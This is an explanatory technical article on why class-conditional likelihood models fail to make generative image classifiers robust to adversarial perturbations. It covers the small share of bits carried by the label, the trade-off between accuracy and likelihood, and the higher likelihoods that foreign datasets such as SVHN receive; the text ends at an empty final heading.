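# Why class-conditional likelihoods fail to make generative image classifiers robust

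## Classifying images by comparing likelihoods

A generative image classifier contains a statistical model of the images in each class. A classifier for airplanes and frogs, for instance, has one model of airplane pictures and another of frog pictures. To classify a new image, it computes how probable the image is under each model and picks the class with the highest value. Most image classifiers instead use a neural network that takes in the pixels and outputs a probability for each class, without modeling what the images look like.

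Interest in generative classifiers grew around 2018 because an attacker can make an ordinary network predict almost any class by changing an image's pixels by amounts that people barely notice. Several research groups expected a classifier that models each class to be harder to fool and to reject images unlike any in its training data. The approach had some success on small images of handwritten digits but mostly failed on photographs because of what the likelihood of an image measures.

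### Bayes' rule as a classifier

Write x for an image and y for its class. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class given the image:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The term p(x|y) is the class-conditional likelihood, the probability of image x given that its class is y. The prior p(y) is the share of images that belong to class y, and p(x) is the sum of p(x|y)p(y) over all classes. Since p(x) is the same for every class, it does not affect the choice, so the rule is often written as p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y)p(y). If all classes are equally common, the rule reduces to choosing the class with the largest p(x|y). This takes one likelihood computation per class, so the total computation grows linearly with the number of classes, as *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out.

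Suppose the airplane model assigns an image a probability of 0.002 and the frog model assigns it 0.0005. (Real images have vastly smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) The classifier multiplies each of these by the prior for its class. With equal priors, the probability of "airplane" is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00025) = 0.8. If nine images in ten are frogs, the products become 0.0002 and 0.00045, the probability of "airplane" drops to 0.31, and the classifier labels the image "frog".

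Suppose both likelihoods are a million times smaller for a second, stranger image. With equal priors, the classifier still gives "airplane" a probability of 0.8, because only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. The logarithm of this ratio is the log-likelihood margin, which is log p(x|y) for the winning class minus log p(x|y) for the runner-up. The margin is log 4, or 2 bits, for both images, but p(x) is a million times lower for the stranger one.

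A discriminative classifier models p(y|x) directly and does not model p(x). The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares the discriminative approach to telling German from Portuguese by looking for features that differ, and the generative approach to learning to speak both languages. A drawback of the discriminative approach, according to the book, is that a model trained only on stars and galaxies may classify a quasar as one of the two with near certainty.

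The discriminative shortcut also has advantages. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) cites Ng and Jordan's comparison of naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier, with logistic regression, a discriminative one. Their results suggest that the discriminative classifier tends to make fewer errors once it has enough data, although the generative one may need less data to reach its own, higher minimum error. Accuracy was therefore never the main reason to use generative classifiers for images.

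### Likelihood, density and bits per dimension

A digital image is a list of whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255, and a model can give each possible list a probability. Many models instead treat pixel values as continuous and give a density, which is probability per unit of volume and can exceed 1. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes how a continuous model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood, even on test images, by putting ever taller and thinner spikes of density on the whole numbers, where all real pixel values lie. The usual remedy is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The average log-density of the noisy images is then a lower bound on the log-probability of the original ones, so the two kinds of model can be compared.

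Log-likelihoods grow with image size, so researchers divide by the number of pixel values d. The result is bits per dimension, −log p(x) / (d log 2), and lower means more likely. It is the average number of bits per pixel value that a lossless compression scheme built on the model would need. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 brightness levels scores 8 bits per dimension, or 24,576 bits for the whole image. The best model in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) scored 3.00 on photographs of this size, or 9,216 bits per image.

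Measuring likelihood in bits per dimension makes large differences look small. A gap of 0.01 comes to about 31 bits over such an image, a likelihood ratio of nearly two billion to one.

### How four kinds of model assign a likelihood

Any of the following models can be made class-conditional by training a separate copy for each class or by supplying the class label as an extra input.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which models each image x as generated from a short hidden code z. A decoder network turns each code into a distribution over images, p(x|z). The likelihood of an image is the average of p(x|z) over all possible codes, which is impractical to compute. The VAE therefore uses an encoder network to estimate which codes could plausibly have produced the image, and computes the evidence lower bound (ELBO) on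 the log-likelihood instead. The ELBO is the expected log p(x|z) under the encoder's distribution of codes, which measures how well they reconstruct the image, minus a penalty for how far that distribution departs from the prior over codes. The true log-likelihood exceeds the bound by an amount that depends on how well the encoder approximates the true distribution of codes given the image. A classifier that compares bounds thus assumes that this error is about equal for all classes, or at least smaller than the margin between their bounds.

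Autoregressive models compute the likelihood exactly, without a bound. They predict each pixel value from those before it, row by row, and the likelihood is the product of the probabilities they give to the actual values, p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) p(x₃|x₁,x₂)⋯. In the models of van den Oord and colleagues, each prediction gives a probability for each of the 256 levels of a color channel. Within each pixel, the models predict red first, then green given red, then blue given both. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm turns the product into a sum measured in bits. A value given a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and a value given 1/256 adds 8.

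A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps an image x to a point z of the same dimension, where the density is simple, typically a Gaussian. Its likelihood comes from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x. If the network maps a small neighbourhood of images to a large volume of z, those images get a higher density, because the probability in that volume is concentrated in a smaller region. The determinant of a general matrix this large is impractical to compute, so designers build the network from layers whose matrix of derivatives is triangular, which makes the log-determinant a sum of logarithms along the diagonal. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) presented the flow that many later robustness studies used. It reached 3.35 bits per dimension on small colour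 photographs.

A diffusion model uses a network trained to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image until only noise is left. In *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) showed that a deterministic version of this process has the same distribution at every noise level. This version is a continuous-time flow, so a continuous form of the change-of-variables formula gives the likelihood, up to numerical error. Their best model scored 2.99 bits per dimension on the same photographs. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) uses this computation to build a classifier.

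Diffusion classifiers more commonly use an ELBO. The classifier adds noise to the image, predicts that noise under each candidate class, and picks the class with the lowest average error. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) applies this to text-to-image models, with a text prompt in place of the label. The error varies a lot across noise samples, but the difference in error between two prompts varies much less, so comparing prompts on the same noise is more reliable. The method also omits a constant from the bound. *A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models* (2024) argues that this is harmless because the constant depends on neither the image nor the class.

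The method is still used. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) applies it to Stable Diffusion 2, a public text-to-image model, at 50 noise levels per image. Stable Diffusion first compresses the image with an autoencoder, so the classifier compares likelihoods of the compressed version, not of the pixels. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) calls the computation needed to run generative classifiers, especially diffusion-based ones, "impractically high".

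### Attacks, detectors and test images

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier err without changing the true class. Its size is usually measured in one of two ways. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any pixel value. On a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a 32 by 32 colour image, an L2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 steps to every value, or a change of half the brightness range to one value if the rest stay the same. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under the strongest perturbation found within the limit.

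Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the network and can compute how each pixel affects each class score. Projected gradient descent, a typical method, takes many small steps in the direction that most favours an error and moves back within the size limit whenever a step exceeds it. In a black-box attack, they can only submit images and read the answers. When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, therefore ran many attacks against their generative classifier and kept the most damaging result for each image.

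A generative classifier also lets the defender use a likelihood threshold detector, which rejects any input whose likelihood falls below a chosen value. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, compute the mean and standard deviation of −log p(x) on the training images and reject an input if its −log p(x) is too many standard deviations above the mean. In their experiments, they set the cut-off so that it wrongly rejected 5% of clean training images. A variant applies a separate threshold for each class to log p(x, y), the joint log-probability of the image and the predicted class.

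An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the whole defence, including the detector. A white-box attack need not be adaptive. In the main experiments of Li and colleagues, for example, the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know that a detector existed. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) also includes attacks on both the classifier and the detector. One of them adds a penalty that grows as the altered image's likelihood falls further below the detection threshold, which steers the search toward errors that the detector does not flag.

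Four collections of small images recur in this research:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST: items of clothing in the same format, also in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels.
- SVHN: colour crops of house numbers from street photographs, also 32 by 32 pixels.

### Two arguments for robustness

The case for generative classifiers rests on two arguments. The first is about the ratio between class likelihoods, which determines the label, and the second is about how high the likelihood is, which determines whether a detector rejects the image.

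The argument about the ratio rests on how the two kinds of model are trained. A discriminative network only has to separate the classes, so it can rely on a few features that happen to do so and ignore the rest. An attacker then needs to alter only those features. A generative model has to account for every pixel, and Fetaya and colleagues write that such models "cannot discard any information in the input". In an example from Schott and colleagues, a model that has learned that cats have four legs and two pointed ears can check whether an image contains them. A small perturbation leaves the legs and ears in place, so the evidence for "cat" should still outweigh whatever the attacker has added.

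This reasoning has a gap, because the pixels that show the class may carry little weight in the comparison even though every pixel enters the likelihood. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports that generative classifiers are more accurate when test images differ from the training images in realistic ways, which is consistent with the idea that they rely less on a few convenient features. But those differences were not chosen to fool the classifier, so the result may not hold against an attacker who looks for the worst change available.

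A geometric argument suggests that a threshold on likelihood can detect adversarial images. Almost no arrays of pixel values look like photographs. Those that do are thought to lie on or near a thin, curved region called the data manifold, with a part of it for each class. If adversarial perturbations push images off this manifold, and a good model gives low likelihood to whatever lies off it, then adversarial images should fall below the threshold. Li and colleagues call the claim that adversarial examples lie far from the manifold the "off-manifold" conjecture. They give the example of an altered cat picture that a classifier labels "dog". Either the picture is truly ambiguous, or a perfect generative model will give this picture paired with the label "dog" a much lower probability than it gives to real pictures of dogs.

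This argument relies heavily on the model being perfect. Trained models are imperfect, and Li and colleagues note earlier findings that generative models fail to recognise some foreign images as outliers. Gilmer and colleagues had also questioned the conjecture in 2018. They trained classifiers to tell apart points on two concentric spheres and found errors at points that lay exactly on one of the spheres, so an adversarial input does not have to leave the data manifold.

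Fetaya and colleagues reply that generative classifiers might still detect attacks despite this, because detection depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. If the model wrongly lowers the altered image's likelihood under the true class without raising it under the others, the total p(x) falls and the detector still works. The attack goes undetected only if the model gives the image a high likelihood under a wrong class, and a higher one than under the true class. Because a density must integrate to 1, the regions where this happens cannot take up much volume, so the hope was that a small perturbation would rarely reach one.

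## How little the class label adds to an image's likelihood

The class of a small photograph accounts for about 3 of its roughly 10,000 bits, as Fetaya and colleagues showed by splitting a generative model's training loss into a part for the image and a part for the label. A model learns whatever lowers this loss, so it may learn little about how the classes differ, though both arguments for robustness depend on it learning a good deal.

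### Splitting the training loss

Maximum likelihood training minimises the average of −log p(x, y) over the labelled training images. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), this loss is a sum of two terms:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The term −log p(x) measures how well the model predicts the image, whatever its class. The term −log p(y|x) measures how well the model predicts the class from the image, and is the loss that an ordinary discriminative classifier minimises. Many generative classifiers minimise −log p(x|y) instead of the joint loss −log p(x, y), but the two are equivalent for training because they differ only by −log p(y), which does not depend on the model when the class proportions are fixed.

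Suppose the model ignores the label, so that p(x|y) is the same for every class. With C equally common classes, p(y|x) is 1/C for each class, and the label term equals log C. A perfect classifier would reduce this term to 0, so learning everything about the classes lowers it by at most log C per image on average.

For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, log C is 3.32 bits. At 3.05 bits per dimension, an image with 3,072 values takes about 9,370 bits to encode, so the label accounts for at most 0.035% of the total. That is about 0.001 bits per dimension, too small to appear in results reported to two decimal places.

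van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*, had already run into this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. There the label is worth about 10 bits, or 0.003 bits per dimension for images of 32 by 32 pixels. They thought that supplying it might still improve the likelihood significantly, but saw no big difference. The generated images, on the other hand, looked much better. Fetaya and colleagues cite other work in which class-conditional models had slightly worse likelihoods than unconditional ones.

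A similar calculation by Theis and colleagues shows that a change obvious to a viewer can have little effect on the likelihood. Replacing 99% of a good image model's samples with white noise lowers its log-likelihood by at most log 100, or 6.6 bits per image, while different models of CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of bits.

A model loses little likelihood by ignoring the label, but it can lose much more by making a confident mistake. If it gives the true class a probability of one in a million, it loses 20 bits, six times what it would lose by ignoring the label. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that this imbalance pushes models to blur the classes together. They tried to soften the penalty by replacing the Gaussian for each class with heavier-tailed distributions, but saw no significant difference, so this part of the explanation has little direct support.

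### Accuracy after plain likelihood training

To turn Glow into a classifier, Fetaya and colleagues gave each class its own Gaussian in the space of z, the output of the flow. After plain likelihood training on CIFAR-10, the model classified 56.8% of test images correctly and scored 3.47 bits per dimension. (They padded the images with extra channels of noise, so the likelihoods are not exactly comparable with those in other papers.)

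Fetaya and colleagues found the same problem in an autoregressive model. *PixelCNN++* (2017) predicts each colour value with a mixture of several simple distributions, and they changed it to use one component per class. This classifier scored 3.05 bits per dimension but was right only 25.48% of the time, where random guessing would give 10%.

The simplest remedy is to give the label term more weight. For Glow, the reweighted objective is

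loss = −log p(x|y) / D − log p(y|x)

where D is the number of pixel values. In natural-log units, or nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), a CIFAR-10 image at 3.47 bits per dimension contributes about 2.4 to the first term. Ignoring the label adds 2.3 to the second. The two are now of similar size, whereas in the original loss the image outweighed the label by a factor of about 3,000. With this objective, accuracy rose to 83.2% and the likelihood worsened to 3.54 bits per dimension. A similar change took PixelCNN++ to 85.78% accuracy at 3.34 bits per dimension.

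Fetaya and colleagues also proposed a *split prior*, which confines most of the class information to a few dimensions of z. They divide z into a small part z_s, with one dimension per class, and a large remainder z_n. For an image of class 3, the Gaussian for z_s is centred on a vector with a 1 in the third position and 0 elsewhere. The Gaussian for z_n depends on both z_s and the class. Training can then put extra weight on z_s, treating it like the class scores of a discriminative network, without requiring thousands of other dimensions to separate the classes. The split prior did slightly better than reweighting alone, with 84.0% accuracy at 3.53 bits per dimension.

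These gains in accuracy came with lower likelihoods. The rise from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension adds about 215 bits per image, and the rise for PixelCNN++ adds about 890 bits. Both are far more than the 3.32 bits that perfect knowledge of the label could save.

The results on handwritten digits suggest that the label's share of the bits is not the whole explanation. Plain training gave 96.9% accuracy on MNIST, at 0.95 bits per dimension. Fetaya and colleagues enlarged the digits to 32 by 32 pixels, so encoding an image took about 970 bits, and the label accounted for 0.34% of them. That share is about ten times the one on CIFAR-10 but still tiny, yet the model classified well. How easily a model can learn the class while it learns to predict the pixels must therefore matter too.

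### Why a wrong label does not look like an outlier

The per-class thresholds of Li and colleagues rely on a generative model being able to detect when an image comes with the wrong label, even if the model classifies badly on average. Whether the thresholds work depends on how large the log-likelihood margin is compared with the ordinary variation between images.

A confident prediction needs only a small margin. Suppose all classes are equally common and the correct one leads every other by at least m nats. Each of the other C − 1 classes then has at most e^(−m) times the likelihood of the correct one, so

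p(y|x) ≥ 1 / (1 + (C − 1) e^(−m))

The right-hand side reaches 1 − δ when m = log(C − 1) + log((1 − δ)/δ). Fetaya and colleagues use log C + log((1 − δ)/δ), which is slightly larger and so also suffices. With ten classes and δ = 0.00001, this larger value is 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8 nats, or 20 bits. The paper gives "about 6", which is the value in base-10 logarithms. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a negative log-likelihood of more than 6,000 nats, so a model can assign 99.999% probability to a class even when switching to the most likely wrong label lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.2%.

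Fetaya and colleagues checked this on their trained models by plotting two histograms of the negative log-likelihood over the test images, one using each image's correct class and the other using its most likely wrong class. The two values for an image differed much less than the values varied from image to image, so a threshold cannot separate correct image-class pairs from wrong ones.

The same paper used a detection threshold of 4 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, and 21.4% of real test images were already above it. An image at the average of 3.53 would have to become about 1,440 bits less likely before the detector rejected it. For a wrong label alone to cause this, the model would have to give that label a probability below 10^(−430). Such confidence would be unjustified in a classifier that gets 16% of its test images wrong.

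The margin could still serve as a warning if it were unusually small for wrong predictions. But that test would rely on p(y|x), which discriminative classifiers also provide, and the likelihood itself adds almost nothing to it.

### The trade-off between accuracy and likelihood

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) explained the low accuracy geometrically in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*. Their flow maps each image to a point z and places a Gaussian of fixed width around a centre μ_y for each class. Plain training on p(x|y) pulls z toward the centre of its own class without moving it away from the other centres, so the centres tend to collapse together until the model describes images in general.

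The label term of the loss, −log p(y|x), pushes z away from the wrong centres, because being close to them lowers the probability of the correct class. The image term, −log p(x), falls when z is close to any centre, so it also pulls z toward the wrong ones. When the two terms have equal weight, this pull exactly cancels the push.

Ardizzone and colleagues therefore multiply the label term by a factor β. They derive this from the information bottleneck, a principle for learning representations that keep information about the label and discard other information about the input. A flow is invertible, so it cannot discard anything. They add a very small amount of noise to the image to make the amount of retained information finite. The resulting loss is −log p(x) − β log p(y|x), and β = 1 gives plain training. They report the weight as γ = β/D, so γ = 1 means β = 3,072 for CIFAR-10, almost the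 same weighting as in the reweighted Glow.

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) applied the method to ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*. They rescaled β, so even β = 1 in their results gives the label far more weight than plain training does.

| Flow classifier | Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
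| Ardizzone and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | image term only | none | 4.80 |
| | plain p(x\|y) | 38.25% | 4.81 |
| | plain p(x\|y), class centres held apart | 59.96% | 4.83 |
| | γ = 1 | 89.73% | 5.25 |
| | label term only | 91.28% | 17.27 |
| Mackowiak and colleagues, ImageNet | image term only | none | 2.59 |
| | β = 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 |
| | β = 8 | 74.59% | 12.35 |
| | label term only | 76.27% | 47.01 |

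Ordinary networks of similar design reached 93.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.40% on ImageNet. The flows came within a few points of this only when their likelihoods were well below the best. A model that scores above 8 bits per dimension predicts pixel values worse than uniform guessing. The most accurate classifiers in the table still apply Bayes' rule to class-conditional densities, but those densities are very poor models of real images.

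(A table in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* lists the 67.30% of Mackowiak and colleagues among results for CIFAR-10. It is an ImageNet result, with a hundred times as many classes, and so much better than it looks there.)

This trade-off comes from the limits of real networks and their training, not from the mathematics. The true distribution of labelled images minimises both terms of the loss at once, so a perfect model would have the best possible likelihood and accuracy. Because real networks fall short of this, gaining a few bits of label information can make the likelihood hundreds of bits worse elsewhere. Fetaya and colleagues concluded that density modelling and robust classification "may fundamentally be at odds". Later results count against this for ordinary accuracy, since the model in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* reached 95.04% on CIFAR-10 at 3.11 bits per dimension.

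*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* also found that accuracy improved when loss on held-out images fell and worsened when it rose. As a diffusion classifier learned to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of faces, its loss fell and its accuracy rose. On a set of bird photographs, the loss later rose again because of overfitting, and accuracy dropped. These findings are compatible with the table, because they follow a single model during training, whereas the table compares models with different objectives.

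### Energy-based classifiers and newer flows

A different design starts from a discriminative network. Such a network computes a score f(x)[y] for each class, and turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use this spare degree of freedom to represent the density of the image. In their joint energy-based model, or JEM,

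p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Summing over the classes gives p(x), and dividing by p(x) gives back the usual class probabilities, with Z cancelled out.

Grathwohl and colleagues train JEM on the unweighted sum log p(x) + log p(y|x), the same split as before. The label term is easy to compute exactly, but the image term requires samples from the model. They generate each sample by starting from an existing image or noise and repeatedly moving it toward higher density while adding a little noise. JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the same network trained only to classify.

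When Grathwohl and colleagues trained the same network on p(x|y) instead, accuracy fell to 30.1%. They attribute the drop to unknown normalizing constants rather than a neglected label. Each class then has its own constant in place of the shared Z, so the class scores are no longer comparable. JEM is also hard to place in the trade-off, because its bits per dimension can't be computed without Z. They measured sample quality instead, which was close to that of the best generative models on one measure and clearly worse on another. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses JEMs as generative classifiers.

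JEM classifies accurately without extra weight on the label, which shows that how much class information a model learns depends on the network and the training method as well as the size of the label term.

Better flows still have this problem. In *Flowing Backwards*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested TARFlow, a recent transformer-based flow, on ImageNet. They gave the model an equal blend of all 1,000 class labels and picked the class whose share, if increased, would raise the likelihood fastest. This avoided computing a separate likelihood for each class. They found that flows trained on likelihood alone classify poorly. Accuracy and image quality both improved when they also trained the flow's internal features to match those of a pretrained vision network, which supplied the class information that likelihood training had not.

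### What the comparison cancels

A small label term does not by itself make a classifier fragile, because the thousands of bits in log p(x) cancel when the classifier compares classes. A discriminative classifier uses only the label term, and it needs the same 13.8 nats to reach 99.999% confidence. If a margin that is small relative to log p(x) were enough to make a classifier fragile, no classifier of photographs could be robust.

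*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* gives an example of how much can cancel. Take any generative classifier and mix the same unrelated density into every class:

p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) p_other(x)

As λ approaches 0, samples from the model look more and more like samples from p_other. The ranking of the classes stays the same, and so does the accuracy if the priors are equal, but the margin shrinks. For example, if the likelihoods for "airplane" and "frog" are 0.002 and 0.0005, and p_other(x) is 0.01, then mixing each likelihood equally with p_other(x) gives 0.006 and 0.00525. The classifier still picks "airplane", but the probability it assigns to that class falls from 0.8 to 0.53.

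Robustness therefore depends on how much a perturbation changes the difference between the class log-likelihoods. If the top class leads by 20 bits, a perturbation that lowers only that class's log-likelihood by 21 bits changes the prediction. Model errors affect the difference in the same way. If each class has a separate model, an error of 0.01 bits per dimension in one of them adds up to 31 bits on a CIFAR-10 image, which is more than the 20-bit lead.

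In the flow of Ardizzone and colleagues, a single network serves all classes, so the determinant in the change-of-variables formula is the same for each class and cancels exactly. Since their Gaussians all have the same width, the rest simplifies to

log p(x|y₁) − log p(x|y₂) = (μ₁ − μ₂)·z + constant

This is a linear classifier applied to z, much like the last layer of an ordinary network. The model's decision between two classes depends only on where z lies along the line through their centres. Whether a small perturbation can move z far enough to change the decision depends on what the network has learned to encode along that line.

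Schott and colleagues hoped that a generative model would check a cat picture for legs and ears. When Ardizzone and colleagues generated images from the Gaussian for frogs, they got only textures, with no recognisable animal. They concluded that their model identified frogs by texture alone.

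## Foreign images that score higher than the training images

A likelihood threshold detector works only if unfamiliar images get lower likelihoods than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found the opposite for several common pairs of image datasets. Models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

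### Results with Glow

Nalisnick and colleagues trained small versions of Glow without class labels, so their results concern p(x), which a detector uses, rather than the choice between classes. They scored test images from the training collection, images from another collection of the same size and format, and artificial images.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
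| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| | plain grey image | 0.589 |
| | random pixels | 15.773 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| | Fashion-MNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
| | plain black image | 0.339 |
| | random pixels | 8.686 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 |
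| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 |

The house numbers took 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than the CIFAR-10 test images, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image, which means a higher likelihood. MNIST digits took about 880 fewer bits per image than Fashion-MNIST images. In both cases, histograms showed that the whole foreign collection had shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few outliers cannot account for the averages.

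With the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' detector would reject random pixels, which take almost twice as many bits to encode as they would under uniform guessing. It would accept the house numbers and the highest-scoring image, a plain grey square.

### Controls

The reversal also occurred with other datasets. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in an earlier type of flow, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, so neither the flow's architecture nor its way of computing likelihoods is the only cause. Choi and Jang independently reported the result for Glow and SVHN the same year.

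Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, but the gap hardly changed. This suggests that the effect does not come from each model favouring different foreign images by accident. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, because SVHN scored better than CIFAR-10 throughout training.

The effect ran in one direction only. A Glow trained on SVHN gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10, and one trained on MNIST gave lower likelihoods to Fashion-MNIST. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, account for such cases with a decomposition by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. The average number of bits that a model p needs for images from a distribution Q is

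H(Q) + KL(Q‖p)

The entropy H(Q) is the average negative log-likelihood of images from Q under the best possible model of Q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖p) is the increase from using p instead. Foreign images score higher on average than the training images when their entropy is lower by more than their divergence from p is higher.

The table gives a rough estimate of both parts. A Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension to encode SVHN, and one trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.389, so training on CIFAR-10 instead adds only about 0.33. When each dataset is encoded by its own model, SVHN takes 1.4 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10. For a model trained on SVHN to score CIFAR-10 higher than SVHN, it would have to encode CIFAR-10 in fewer than about 2.06 bits per dimension, but even the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needs 3.464.

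### Latent density and volume

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the latent log-density, log p(z), and a volume term, the log-determinant. Nalisnick and colleagues computed the two separately for the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN images had slightly lower log p(z) than CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope for foreign images, but their volume term was so much higher that their total log-likelihood was also higher.

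In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found a similar imbalance within CIFAR-10. They ranked its images by Glow's likelihood and by each term separately. The rank correlation with the likelihood order, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.9975 for the volume term and 0.588 for log p(z).

Another reason to suspect the volume term is that training rewards the flow for making it large, which makes z more sensitive to small changes in the image, whereas many methods for making networks robust penalise such sensitivity. To test whether this term causes the reversal, Nalisnick and colleagues built a version of Glow whose layers shift values by an amount that depends on the image, but in which any rescaling is the same for every image. The volume term is then also the same for every image, so only log p(z) can affect the ranking.

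SVHN still scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training images, so the reversal does not require a volume term that varies between images. In an ordinary Glow, however, that term accounts for most of the effect. When the term is constant, the flow instead places SVHN images closer to the centre of the Gaussian.

### The variance explanation

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result for constant-volume Glow by approximating the log-likelihood near a single image x₀:

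log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of the log-likelihood at x₀, and H now stands for the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how it curves. The next step is to average this expression over the foreign images and over the training images, and subtract. The first term is the same in both averages and cancels. If both collections have x₀ as their mean image, then x − x₀ averages to zero and the gradient term disappears as well. This leaves

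average for foreign images − average for training images ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_foreign − Σ_training)]

where each Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much every pixel value varies and how the values vary together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

In constant-volume Glow, the volume term has no curvature, so H depends only on the Gaussian density of z. The logarithm of a Gaussian curves downward in every direction. Nalisnick and colleagues also assume that pixel values vary independently of one another, which reduces the expression to one term per colour channel. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, it becomes

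(1/2σ²) [α₁² (61.9 − 49.6) + α₂² (59.2 − 52.7) + α₃² (68.1 − 53.6)]

The first number in each bracket is the variance of CIFAR-10 in one channel, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the second is the same sum for SVHN. The α's come from the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian for z. All three differences are positive and squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. This would explain why neither more training nor an ensemble removed the gap. Replacing the Gaussian with another density whose logarithm curves downward would not change the sign of the predicted difference.

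Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. A Gaussian is densest at its centre, so images bunched around the centre get high likelihoods, even though in thousands of dimensions almost none of the Gaussian's own samples lie there. The explanation also fits the results for models trained on ImageNet. Of these datasets, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN, which got the highest likelihoods, has the smallest. When Nalisnick and colleagues shrank the variance by moving all pixel values toward mid-grey, the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose.

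The derivation relies on several assumptions that are only roughly true. The means of the two collections differ by up to 38 of the 256 brightness levels at some pixels. The expansion is accurate only near x₀, but a typical CIFAR-10 image is at an L2 distance of about 13.8 from the mean image, as calculated from the channel variances. That is more than 27 times the limit of 0.5 often used for adversarial perturbations. The derivation also ignores the curvature of the neural networks that compute the shifts, and it does not cover ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies.

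Even where these assumptions are acceptable, the formula predicts the sign of the gap but not its size. A pixel value typically lies about 58 brightness levels from its mean in SVHN and 64 in CIFAR-10, so the difference in variance is small. For a model that treats every pixel value as an independent Gaussian with the average variance of CIFAR-10, the formula predicts that SVHN's log-likelihood is about 270 nats higher, or 0.13 bits per dimension. This is roughly an eighth of the gap in ordinary Glow.

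### Faint noise reverses the order

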